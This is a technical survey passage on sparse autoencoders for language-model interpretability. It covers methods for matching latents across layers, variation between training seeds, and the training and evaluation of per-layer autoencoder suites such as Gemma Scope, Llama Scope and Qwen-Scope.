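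*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) discusses a latent at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B labeled "mentions of London". When earlier researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote about fashion and design. Laptev and colleagues looked for latents with similar decoder directions in earlier layers and found labels about fashion. The decoder directions agreed with the causal effect, while the original label did not. This is a single case, and they already knew the steering result when they examined it.

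### Matching by weights

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents without running any text through the model. Their method, SAE Match, treats two dictionaries of the same width as the same list in different orders, and looks for the reordering that brings their weights closest together.

They applied it to the JumpReLU SAEs of *Gemma Scope*. The decoder vectors of these SAEs have similar lengths at every layer, while the thresholds grow with the activations. To include this information in the comparison, the method first folds the threshold $\theta_i$ of each latent into its weights:

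$$w'_{\text{enc},i} = \frac{w_{\text{enc},i}}{\theta_i}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc},i} = \frac{b_{\text{enc},i}}{\theta_i}, \qquad w'_{\text{dec},i} = \theta_i\, w_{\text{dec},i}, \qquad \theta'_i = 1.$$

Folding doesn't change the SAE's output. For example, a latent with a threshold of 3 and an input of 6 contributes 6 times a vector of length 1 before folding, and 2 times a vector of length 3 after.

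An algorithm for the linear assignment problem then finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total squared distance between paired weights. For the decoder vectors, the squared lengths add up to the same total under every pairing, so minimising the distance is equivalent to maximising

$$\sum_i \theta^A_i\,\theta^B_{\pi(i)} \cos\!\left(w^A_{\text{dec},i},\, w^B_{\text{dec},\pi(i)}\right)$$

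when the original decoder vectors have length 1. Without folding, every cosine would count equally. With it, latents with high thresholds count for more.

A one-to-one pairing can give a latent a partner that isn't its closest match. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has a cosine of 0.85 with B1 and 0.2 with B2. Both are closest to B1. With equal thresholds, the algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because those cosines add up to 1.65 and the alternative adds up to 1.1. The algorithm also assigns partners to latents that have no counterpart, and a researcher can recognise these only by their large distance from the partner they were given.

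Balagansky and his co-authors tested the matches on the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. A language model compared the descriptions of matched latents in roughly 1,600 trials and rated them as the same, possibly the same or different. Folding improved the ratings. Almost no pairs in the first layers had the same meaning, and the share that did began to rise only after layer 10. When they matched layers 10, 12 and 20 to later layers, the similarity declined gradually but remained noticeable for about five layers. Chaining the matches between neighbouring layers worked over short distances, but over longer ones the results diverged from those of direct matching, presumably because errors accumulate.

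The poor results in the early layers may come partly from the choice of SAEs. The SAE for layer 2 has 141 active latents on an average token, the one for layer 3 has 59, and the one for layer 4 has 125, while every SAE from layer 6 to layer 24 has between 69 and 83. With a one-to-one pairing, at least 82 of the 141 latents active at layer 2 cannot have an active partner at layer 3, even if the model has the same features at both layers. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar sparsity, the matched latents explained more of the next layer's variance.

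They also used the matches to skip a layer of the model. They encoded the activation at one layer, reordered the latents according to the pairing, decoded them with the next layer's decoder, and ran the remaining layers on the result. The prediction loss rose little from layer 10 onwards. But a control without matching, which decoded with the original layer's decoder, did about as well in the later layers and better in the early ones. The experiment shows that neighbouring layers contain similar vectors, which is weak evidence that the individual matches are right.

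### Matching by activity

Balcells and colleagues used firing tests on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Each layer's SAE had 24,576 latents, giving more than six billion pairs of latents in adjacent layers. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and computed the correlation for each pair. They counted a latent as passed through if at least one latent in the next layer had a correlation of 0.95 or more with it, and as disappearing otherwise. They counted a latent as appearing if no latent in the previous layer met that threshold.

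More than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers. Others persisted across several layers. A latent for the word "panic" had a close counterpart in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. In a suite with one autoencoder per layer, each of these copies takes up a place in a dictionary without adding information.

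The shares depend heavily on the cut-off. The experimenters chose 0.95 by looking at pairs of latents near a trial value, judging from the GPT-3.5 labels whether the two latents in each pair seemed equivalent, and adjusting the value. Some of the errors in the description test therefore also affect the firing test.

A high cut-off also makes a latent that splits look like one that disappears. Suppose an earlier latent fires on 2,000 of a million tokens, and two later latents each fire on a different half of those tokens. If all activations are equally strong, the earlier latent's correlation with each later latent is only 0.71. By the 0.95 rule, one latent has disappeared and two have appeared, although the two later latents together fire on all 2,000 tokens.

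To find such cases, the team also measured how often an earlier latent was active when a later one fired, and the reverse. One latent at layer 2 was for the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 specialised in court evidence. Other latents resembled logical combinations of earlier ones. A latent at layer 2 for mentions of Estonia almost never fired unless two latents at layer 1 also fired, one for places in the Baltic region and one mainly for names connected with Estonia.

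A latent could also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE failed to learn its feature. If so, the feature should remain in that SAE's reconstruction error. The team measured how much of this error lay along the old latent's decoder direction and found no sign of the missing features. They concluded that the features had probably ceased to exist in that form, perhaps because they had split or merged. But the check would miss a feature whose direction had changed, because it measured error only along the old direction.

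Correlated latents need not be causally connected, so the team also removed the earlier latent in each sampled pair and measured the change in the later one. The average effect tended to rise with the correlation, but the relationship was loose. They removed one latent at a time, which understates a latent's effect when another can compensate for its removal.

### Tracing a latent to its source

Laptev and colleagues dropped the one-to-one requirement and compared each residual stream latent with its closest counterpart in three places: the previous layer's residual stream, the same layer's MLP output, and the same layer's attention output. They interpreted the cosine similarities as follows:

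| Closest latent in the previous residual stream | Closest latent in the MLP or attention output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Not similar | The layer passed the feature on |
| Similar | Similar | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Not similar | Similar | The layer created the feature |
| Not similar | Not similar | Unexplained |

The similarity needed to call two latents a match varies by layer, and the interpretation can depend on it. One latent at layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B was part of a chain about particle physics. It had a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and measurements, and 0.30 with its closest counterpart in the previous residual stream, which concerned dark matter. Laptev and his co-authors regard it as an existing feature that the MLP changed. The best match among 16,000 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a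 cosine of about 0.08, so 0.30 is not a coincidence. But a cosine of 0.30 means that only 9% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other, and a researcher with a stricter standard would say that layer 7 had created the feature.

To check the method against activity, the team recorded which of a latent's matched predecessors were active whenever it fired. In layers 0 to 5, many latents fired without any active predecessor. Layers 6 to 15 were fairly stable. From layer 16, more and more latents had a predecessor only in the previous residual stream, and after layer 18, fewer new latents came from the MLPs. Over the whole model, latents without an active predecessor were the largest group, which could be due to sporadic activations or matching errors.

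The finding that later layers create few new features agrees with SAE Match, which also found better matches in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. It contrasts with the results for GPT-2 small, where turnover was highest late in the model. The models may differ, but the studies also used different tests. Balcells and his co-authors tried decoder cosines on GPT-2 small and abandoned them after unpromising early results, while Laptev and colleagues found them to be a good proxy for correlated firing. None of these studies applied both tests, with the same cut-offs, to both models.

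To test causation, Laptev's team subtracted predecessors from the activations at layers 6, 12 and 18. Removing the closest match turned off the later latent more often than removing a random one of the five closest, so the cosine ranking contains causal information. But in most cases the latent turned off only when they removed every active predecessor, and in many it was about as likely to stay active with no matched predecessor left. Matching decoder directions therefore finds only some of a latent's causes.

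The same latent could also have different sources on different tokens, so whether a feature persists can depend on the text. For example, a latent that the attention block seemed to create in one sentence might already be present in the residual stream in another.

### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers. The same latent can fire at any layer, which avoids the need to match latents between layers. Each layer's activation vector at each token is a separate training example, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 24,000 examples in a 24-layer model.

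On the three smallest Pythia models, the shared SAE reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained on single layers. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was between 0.08 and 0.11 for the five Pythia models, which have up to 1.4 billion parameters, and 0.21 for Gemma 2 2B. Training it takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same number of tokens.

To measure persistence, Lawson and his co-authors turned each latent's activity on a token into a probability distribution over layers. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the distribution is

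$$P(L=\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

The distribution of a latent's activity across layers has zero variance if the latent fires at only one layer, and the variance grows as the activity spreads out. One can also combine all the tokens on which the latent fires and compute the variance of the combined distribution.

The variance of the layer at which a latent is active can be very different over a dataset than on a single token. For example, a latent might fire only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the rest. Its mean layer over the dataset is 6 and its variance is 9, but its variance on any single token is 0. A second latent might be equally active at layers 3 to 9 whenever it fires, which gives a variance of 4 both on each token and over the dataset. Only the second latent represents a feature that persists from one layer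 to the next, although the first has the larger variance over the dataset.

Real latents were more like the one that switches layers. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance of a latent's distribution over layers was between 54% and 88% of the variance for all latents together. On a single token, the variance was about 1% to 10% of the latent's variance over the dataset. If total activity were spread evenly over a 24-layer model, ratios of 70% and 5% would give a latent's activity a standard deviation of nearly six layers over the dataset but about 1.3 layers on a single token.

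This surprised the researchers, who had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. They checked whether the SAE had learned several copies of each latent for use at different layers. Few pairs of latents had very similar decoder directions, so near-identical copies do not explain this. The check would not have detected copies with substantially different directions.

They then used the tuned lens to translate each layer's activations into a more similar basis before encoding. This increased the spread across layers on single tokens, as expected if changes in direction between layers had prevented latents from staying active. But it reduced the spread over the dataset, and latents still tended to fire at few layers on any one token. Differences in basis that the tuned lens can correct therefore explain only part of the result.

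Over the dataset, the spread broadly rose with the size of the Pythia model. The activations of adjacent layers also became more similar in larger models, which would make it easier for one latent to work at several layers. But the entropy of the distributions rose only slightly with model size, and the number of layers at which a latent fired often enough to exceed a fixed threshold showed no clear trend. Extrapolating from these models to ones with hundreds of billions of parameters would be risky.

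### Two seeds at one layer

SAE Match and the studies by Balcells, Laptev and their co-authors compare SAEs from different layers. None compares two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random initial weights. This baseline matters because, as Barez and colleagues note, such SAEs often share fewer than half their latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Just 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. They found the same pattern in several layers of three models. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to decompose activations, not as the complete list of features the model uses.

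In models with massive activations, Delisle and Tan found that the disagreement between seeds was greater among the most important latents than across the whole dictionary. They ranked latents by how much the prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero, and counted a latent as shared if the other SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the five worst-affected models, the seeds shared 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary but only 5% to 11% of the top 50 latents.

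TopK SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different latents because massive activations create a dominant direction. Call this direction $v$, and suppose an SAE has to reconstruct $10v$. A single latent with direction $v$ can do this with an activation of 10. Two latents with directions $0.6v + 0.8u$ and $0.6v - 0.8u$, where $u$ is at right angles to $v$, can do it just as well with activations of 8.33 each, because their sideways parts cancel. A TopK SAE has no penalty on the size of activations, so its training doesn't favor the single latent, and different seeds can produce different sets of sideways directions. An L1 penalty does favor the single latent, because it is proportional to the total activation, which is 10 for the single latent and 16.7 for the pair. This explains why 95% to 100% of the top latents matched across seeds in SAEs with such a penalty.

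The cancellation also makes these latents look important. Removing one of the pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, an error of length 6.67 in the activation. In four models, removing only the sideways part of the top latents did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing them entirely. Much of their measured importance therefore comes from how the SAE divided up one large vector.

When Delisle and Tan kept the dominant direction out of the SAE, the top latents became far more reproducible, with 73% to 99.5% shared in the affected models. They also trained crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries that cover several sets of activations at once, on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. In these crosscoders, the proportion of the top 50 latents shared between seeds rose from 3 to 4% to 83 to 93%. Across whole SAE dictionaries, however, sharing stayed between 44% and 68%.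 Massive activations explain most of the disagreement about the top latents, but little of the disagreement about the rest.

The baseline also changes with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, two seeds shared 14% of their top latents at layer 3, 8% at layer 12 and 96% at the final layer, where the dominant direction is weak. The top latents of layers 3 and 12 would barely overlap, but this wouldn't show that the layers do different things, because the top latents from two seeds at layer 12 barely overlap either.

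### Latents near the cutoff

A TopK SAE can also exaggerate small differences between activations. Suppose it keeps two latents, and the three highest encoder outputs are 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. If the 3.0 rises to 3.2, its latent goes from 0 to 3.2, and the latent at 3.1 drops to 0. The activation vector has hardly changed, but by a firing test one latent has appeared and another has disappeared.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set single latents to zero in public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. This changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the latents that turned on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in latent activations. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where a latent's activation rises smoothly from zero, such latents accounted for only 5%.

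On a grammar task, Li found that the latents entering and leaving between layers, once decoded, added up to a larger change than the model had made. Latent turnover can therefore overstate how much the residual stream changes. This may also explain part of Lawson's result, because the multi-layer SAE was a TopK SAE with only 32 active latents. A feature that persisted at nearly constant strength could still drop out at the next layer if others overtook it.

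Li also trained SAEs with different seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M and tried to carry an attribution graph from one seed to another. An attribution graph estimates how each latent at one layer affects the latents at the next. Much of the graph was lost when each seed kept only its own active latents, and the lost part belonged to latents just below the cutoff. Two seeds can thus respond similarly to a text and still have different active latents. Delisle and Tan cite a similar finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that individual latents often don't recur between seeds, though the subspaces they span largely do.

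### How much of the difference is training noise

The published figures for seeds and for layers are of similar size.

| Comparison | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent layers of GPT-2 small (Balcells and colleagues) | Firing correlation of at least 0.95 | More than 50% appear or disappear, up to 80% in later layers |
| Two seeds at one layer, five models (Delisle and Tan) | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 37–53% have no counterpart |
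| Two seeds at one MLP of Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | Shared latents between seeds | 70% have no counterpart |

The figures come from different tests and SAEs, so they can't simply be subtracted from one another. But a rough calculation shows how much the baseline could matter. Let $r$ be the share of latents that recur between seeds at one layer, $p$ the share of features that actually persist to the next layer, and $c$ the share of latents for which a researcher finds a counterpart there. If failures to recur and failures to persist are independent, then $c = rp$. If the same latents tend to fail in both ways, $p$ is lower than $c/r$, and in the extreme case it equals $c$.

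Suppose $r$ is 55%, near the middle of Delisle and Tan's range. If a researcher finds counterparts for 45% of latents, the apparent turnover is 55%. The real share of features that persist would lie between 45% and 82%, so training noise could account for anything from none of the apparent turnover to two-thirds of it. If the researcher finds counterparts for only 20% of latents, the apparent turnover is 80%, and noise could account for at most about a fifth of it. With Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% for $r$, that limit would rise to nearly three-fifths.

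Noise could also be smaller than these figures imply. SAEs for neighbouring layers that start from the same initial weights and train on the same text in the same order may agree better than two SAEs with different seeds.

Differences between random seeds cannot explain all of the change between layers. The multi-layer SAE uses one dictionary for every layer, so its results do not reflect such differences, yet its latents still tend to fire at only a few layers on a given token. Linear maps between layers, which involve no SAE, also leave some of the later layer's variance unexplained. These findings are stronger evidence than counts of unmatched latents that dictionaries do not carry over between layers, although TopK selection may make the multi-layer SAE's latents seem active at fewer layers than they are.

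Directly estimating how much the model's features change between layers would require training a second SAE with a new seed at each layer compared. Researchers could then run the same test within and between layers, using the same width, sparsity and cut-off, and attribute to the model only the turnover that exceeds the disagreement between seeds.

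## How a set of per-layer autoencoders is trained

A per-layer suite needs a separate training run for every combination of layer, site, width and sparsity level that it covers. With $L$ layers, $S$ sites, $W$ widths and $K$ sparsity levels, the number of SAEs is

$$N = L \times S \times W \times K.$$

The language model determines the number of layers, $L$, and the researchers choose the sites, widths and sparsity levels. For a 32-layer model, three sites, two widths and two sparsity levels require 384 SAEs. A third width would add 192, one for each combination of layer, site and sparsity level.

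Each SAE's objective uses only one layer's activations, so the training runs are independent. Researchers can use the same text, the same pass through the language model and most of the same training settings for every layer, but they have to train each SAE separately and then check it.

### Choosing text and collecting activations

Researchers usually choose text that resembles the language model's training data. Lieberum and colleagues used text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. For *Llama Scope*, a suite of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) sampled text from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and papers.

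The choice of training text limits what the SAEs learn. When Lieberum et al. tested their SAEs on different kinds of text, the SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect the cause is that the training text was mostly English. The length of the training documents also matters, though less. He et al. cut every document at 1,024 tokens, and on texts of 8,192 tokens the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data.

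One pass through the language model computes the activations of all its layers. Both teams discarded the activations of the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. Qwen Team (2026) also discarded activations with extremely large norms when training *Qwen-Scope*, a suite of autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. These activations occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a text, where massive activations tend to appear.

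A few unusually long activations can dominate training. Suppose that one activation in 1,000 is 100 times as long as the others, and that an SAE misses the same share of every activation's squared length. The long activation then contributes 10,000 times as much squared error as an ordinary one, and 91% of the total loss, so training would mostly improve its reconstruction. Filtering out long activations prevents this, but the SAE then never learns to reconstruct them, so its latents may be unreliable on the tokens where they occur.

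### Saving activations or regenerating them

Activations take up far more space than text. A token of text takes 2 bytes, while its activation at one site of Llama 3.1 8B takes 8,192 bytes (4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each).

Lieberum and colleagues saved their activations to disk. At 32-bit precision, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Saving them also let the team retrain SAEs with different sparsity settings whenever they wanted. They would favour regenerating activations when disk space is limited, disks are slow, or researchers know in advance exactly which settings they will use.

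Disk speed matters because an SAE is small enough to process data quickly. In Gemma Scope, one training step for an SAE with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight chips and used 4,096 activations. Each activation consists of 3,584 four-byte numbers, so the SAE needed about 59 megabytes per step, or 1.3 gigabytes per second. To avoid reading the same data separately for every SAE, the team set up servers that read the activations for one layer and site and passed them to all the SAEs training there. These SAEs trained at different speeds and did not always receive the same data in the same order, so two SAEs for one layer may differ slightly for reasons other than their width or sparsity.

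He et al. regenerated activations during training. The language model fills a buffer, the SAE trains on random draws from it, and the language model refills it once training has used half of it. This method needs no large disks, and one A100 GPU is enough to train an SAE on a model of this size. With several GPUs, each holds a full copy of the language model, because generating activations is slow but needs relatively little memory. Each GPU holds only a slice of the SAE, because training a wide SAE is fast but needs a lot of memory. The disadvantage of this method is that two SAEs with different widths at the same site each need their own pass through the language model.

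He's team estimated that saving activations in advance would require about 2 terabytes of storage, which would hold only about 240 million of Llama's activations. This estimate is not directly comparable to the 100 tebibytes in Gemma Scope because the two figures describe very different amounts of data.

The activations need shuffling because those from one document resemble one another. If documents are 1,024 tokens long, 4,096 consecutive activations come from just four documents, and a training step on them would fit the SAE too closely to the subjects of those four. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million, so 4,096 random draws from one group would come from nearly a thousand such documents. They suspect that shuffling the whole dataset would not improve the results much, but did not test this systematically.

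### Training layers in parallel or in turn

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early per-layer suite of 48 sparse dictionaries for the 12-layer GPT-2 small: 12 on attention outputs, 24 on the residual stream (before each attention block and each MLP), and 12 transcoders. Each SAE was trained on 1 billion tokens, which took 20 hours on one A100 GPU. If the transcoders took as long, the whole set would need 960 GPU-hours, which is 40 days on one GPU or 20 hours on 48 GPUs in parallel.

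It does save computation if the runs share activations. Suppose researchers want one residual stream SAE for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, all trained on the same text. If they train the SAEs in turn and regenerate the activations each time, they can stop the language model at the layer they need, so the SAE for layer 1 takes 1/32 of a full pass over the text and the SAE for layer 32 takes a whole one. Together, the runs take

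$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 32}{32} = 16.5$$

full passes. Training all 32 SAEs at once takes only one pass, but all of them have to be in memory together. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 268 million weights in this model. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, which together with the weight and its gradient take 16 bytes at 32-bit precision. That makes 4.3 gigabytes per SAE and 137 gigabytes for all 32, more than an A100 with 80 gigabytes can hold.

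A compromise is to train the SAEs for eight layers at a time, which takes 34 gigabytes of memory and, if each pass stops at the last layer of its group, the equivalent of 2.5 full passes. If researchers have enough disk space, they can avoid the trade-off between memory and repeated work by saving the activations from a single pass and then training the SAEs in any order.

### One group of settings for every layer

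Gemma Scope uses the same learning rate, batch size and other optimiser settings for every SAE, whatever its layer or site. He et al. also use a single learning rate for all their SAEs. Both teams can do this because they first normalise the activations. The effect of each setting depends on the length of the activations, so without normalisation they would have to search for good settings at every layer.

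A sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ that suits one layer may not suit another whose activations have a different length. The loss of a JumpReLU SAE is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. If the activations at some layer are $c$ times as long, the squared error is $c^2$ times as large, but the number of active latents stays the same, so $\lambda$ would also have to be $c^2$ times as large to keep the two terms in balance. For example, with $\lambda = 0.0006$, one of the values in Gemma Scope, activating one more latent lowers the loss if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.0006. That is 0.06% of the mean squared norm at a layer where this norm is 1, but only 0.0006% at a layer where activations are ten times as long, so the second SAE would activate many more latents. With an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the activations, $\lambda$ would have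 to be $c$ times as large.

JumpReLU training has a second setting that depends on scale, the width of a narrow window around each latent's threshold. The straight-through estimator uses the inputs that fall within this window to estimate how to move the threshold. If activations are 100 times as long, a window of the same width contains roughly a hundredth as many inputs. Lieberum and colleagues found that if the window is too narrow, the estimates become so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE does not become sparse. If it is too wide, the reconstructions get worse. A width of 0.001 worked well across several layers and sites once they had normalised the activations.

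They normalised as McDougall's team later did, dividing each layer's activations by a number $C$ that brings the mean squared norm to 1. To fold $C$ back into the SAE after training, they replaced its biases and thresholds with

$$b'_{\text{enc}} = C\,b_{\text{enc}} - C\,W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = C\,b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta.$$

The middle term appears because the SAE subtracts the decoder bias from its input during training. The encoder and decoder matrices do not change. At a layer where $C$ is 50, a threshold of 0.02 becomes 1, and every latent activation becomes 50 times as large. He et al. scale activations for the same purpose but to a different target, a mean norm of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for Llama 3.1 8B.

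Outliers can distort the normalisation as well as the loss. In the earlier example, where one activation in 1,000 is 100 times as long as the others, the mean squared norm is about 11 times that of an ordinary activation. After dividing by $C$, ordinary activations have a squared norm of only 0.09, so a penalty chosen for a squared norm of 1 is about 11 times too strong for them. Researchers should filter out extreme activations before computing $C$.

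### What still needs tuning by layer

Normalisation gives layers the same scale, but one layer may still need more latents than another for an equally accurate reconstruction, so the same $\lambda$ can give their SAEs different values of L0. Ge and colleagues normalised their activations but still used a 50% larger sparsity coefficient for attention outputs than for other sites. Lieberum's team trained SAEs with several values of $\lambda$ at each site and published them all.

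Gemma Scope 2 instead sets a target for L0. McDougall and colleagues use a penalty proportional to

$$\frac{(\|f(x)\|_0 - L^*)^2}{L^*},$$

where $L^*$ is the target. It pushes the number of active latents down when it is above the target and up when it is below. A TopK SAE fixes the number directly. Both designs make it easy to give every layer the same L0, but the quality of the reconstruction then varies between layers, and there is no particular reason why the same L0 should suit all of them.

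For a few SAEs, McDougall's team added a short round of training that also takes the language model's predictions into account. It minimises

$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}},$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error and KL measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. The sizes of these two quantities vary from layer to layer. The factor $\alpha$, which training treats as a constant, makes them equal before $\beta$ sets their relative weight. If MSE is 0.2 and KL is 0.05, $\alpha$ is 4, and with $\beta = 1$ both terms contribute 0.2. This is normalisation applied to the loss, and it again lets one setting serve many layers.

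### Dead latents

Training can leave some latents that never activate. These dead latents use memory and computation without helping to describe anything. They are a particular risk in TopK SAEs, because a latent outside the top $k$ for a token receives no gradient from that token and so can't learn from it.

To limit dead latents, He and colleagues lowered $k$ from 4,096 to 50 over the first 10% of training, so that nearly every latent received some gradient early on. In a comparison at one layer, the SAE trained this way learned faster than one with $k$ fixed at 50, and nearly all of its latents were in use throughout. With the fixed $k$, some latents stayed inactive for about the first third of training. Both SAEs ended with the same reconstruction error. *Qwen-Scope* uses an additional loss, introduced by Gao and colleagues, that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones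 miss. Almost all of its SAEs finished with a negligible number of dead latents.

A latent that looks dead may just activate rarely. He et al. count the latents that never activate in a test of 100,000 tokens and consider a share of about 10% satisfactory. But a latent for something that occurs once in a million tokens would have a 90% chance of staying inactive throughout. They acknowledge that their count includes very rare latents as well as failures.

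Latents that activate too often are also a problem, because they tend to be harder to interpret. He's team aimed for fewer than 2% of the latents in a dictionary to activate on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty for such latents and found that a strong version could eliminate them.

### Scoring the suite

Researchers then score each SAE on new text. Delta loss requires a separate run of the language model for each SAE, because each run replaces a different activation. Gemma Scope's evaluations use 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. He et al. used 50 million, which comes to 12.8 billion tokens for 256 dictionaries, more than most individual Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on.

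Scores from different suites are not always comparable, even if they have similar names. He and colleagues define explained variance as

$$1 - \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2},$$

which compares the error with the activation's whole squared length, while FVU compares it with the variation around the mean. Suppose that half of the average squared length at some layer comes from the mean activation. An SAE with an FVU of 0.2 then has an error equal to 10% of the squared length and an explained variance of 90% by He's formula. Someone who simply subtracted the FVU from 1 would expect 80%.

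The easiest site also differs between suites. He's team reports that residual stream SAEs generally do better than those at other sites, including on delta loss. In both Gemma Scope suites, however, residual stream SAEs have a higher delta loss than the others. The language models, SAE designs and sparsity levels all differ, so it isn't clear which explains the different results. Researchers therefore can't assume that the ranking of sites in one model will hold in another.

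### The main suites

The table compares four suites, counting only the parts of each that cover every layer. Each total except Llama Scope's is the number of layers times the number of sites times the number of settings.

| Suite | Models | Layers covered | Sites | Widths | Training text | Number of SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 26 and 42 | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | 16K and 66K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B) | Gemma pretraining text; 4 billion tokens for 16K, 8 billion for wider SAEs | 408, not counting different sparsity levels |
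| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | The same three, plus transcoders | 33K and 131K | SlimPajama | 256, including 64 transcoders |
| Gemma Scope 2, single-layer SAEs (December 2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | 18, 26, 34, 48 and 62 | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | 16K and 256K | Gemma 3 pretraining text | 2,256 |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 272 in total, from 24 to 64 per model | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | Qwen's in-house pretraining data | 544 |

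Gemma Scope shows how quickly the number of SAEs grows. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000, counting all sparsity levels and some additional SAEs at selected layers. Even so, they trained SAEs with a million latents only on the residual stream, at three layers of each of the two smaller models. For Gemma 2 27B, they covered only three of its 46 layers.

Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of models up to 27B. It also includes transcoders, dictionaries that span several layers, and a version of each SAE for the chat-tuned models. In exchange for this coverage, it offers a smaller choice of SAEs at most layers. The set that covers every layer has two widths and two L0 targets, 10 and 100, at each of three sites, which makes 12 SAEs per layer. The full range is available only at four depths, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. At those depths, the residual stream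 has four widths and the other two sites have three, all with three L0 targets, for a total of 30 SAEs per layer. Offering the full range at all 188 layers would take 5,640 SAEs instead of 2,256.

In the instructions for the Gemma 3 4B suite, McDougall and colleagues recommend widths of 64K or 256K and a medium L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks. They advise users to choose from the four depths unless they are doing full circuit analysis. The set that covers every layer has no SAEs with an L0 target between 30 and 60, so anyone who needs every layer has to use SAEs that are sparser or denser than those generally recommended.

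The four depths also have SAEs trained with additional random seeds, for one combination of width and L0. Researchers could use these to compare how much SAEs differ between seeds with how much they differ between depths. They could not make the same comparison for adjacent layers, because the four depths are at least three layers apart, and at least nine apart in the largest model.

*Qwen-Scope* limits the number of sites instead, training SAEs only on the residual stream. Its seven models have 28, 36, 24, 32, 64, 48 and 40 layers, 272 in all, and each layer has two SAEs, for a total of 544. Covering attention and MLP outputs as well would have raised the total to 1,632. Without those SAEs, a researcher can see that a latent first activates at layer 20, but has no SAE to show whether the attention block or the MLP wrote the feature.

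The difference between the two SAEs at each layer also depends on the model. In the five dense models, both SAEs have the same width, but one has 50 active latents and the other has 100. In the two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP weights for each token, one SAE has 32K latents with 50 active, and the other has 128K with 100 active. If the larger SAE describes a layer better, a user can't tell whether the extra width or the extra active latents made the difference.

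### Newer suites and larger models

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a suite of sparse autoencoders for the instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models. In the 1.7B and 4B models, the suite covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream layer by layer. It includes the sites that Qwen-Scope omits, but for fewer and smaller models.

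Individuals have also trained SAEs for every layer of a model. Shaw (2026), in *gemma-loupe*, covered the 35 text layers of Gemma 4 E2B, using only English web text. Kruger, in *60 Layers of Interpretability*, published SAEs for all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B. Each has 43,008 latents, for a total of about 2.6 million, and the release includes descriptions of 3,000. People outside large laboratories can therefore train SAEs for every layer of a mid-sized model, at least with one site and one setting per layer.

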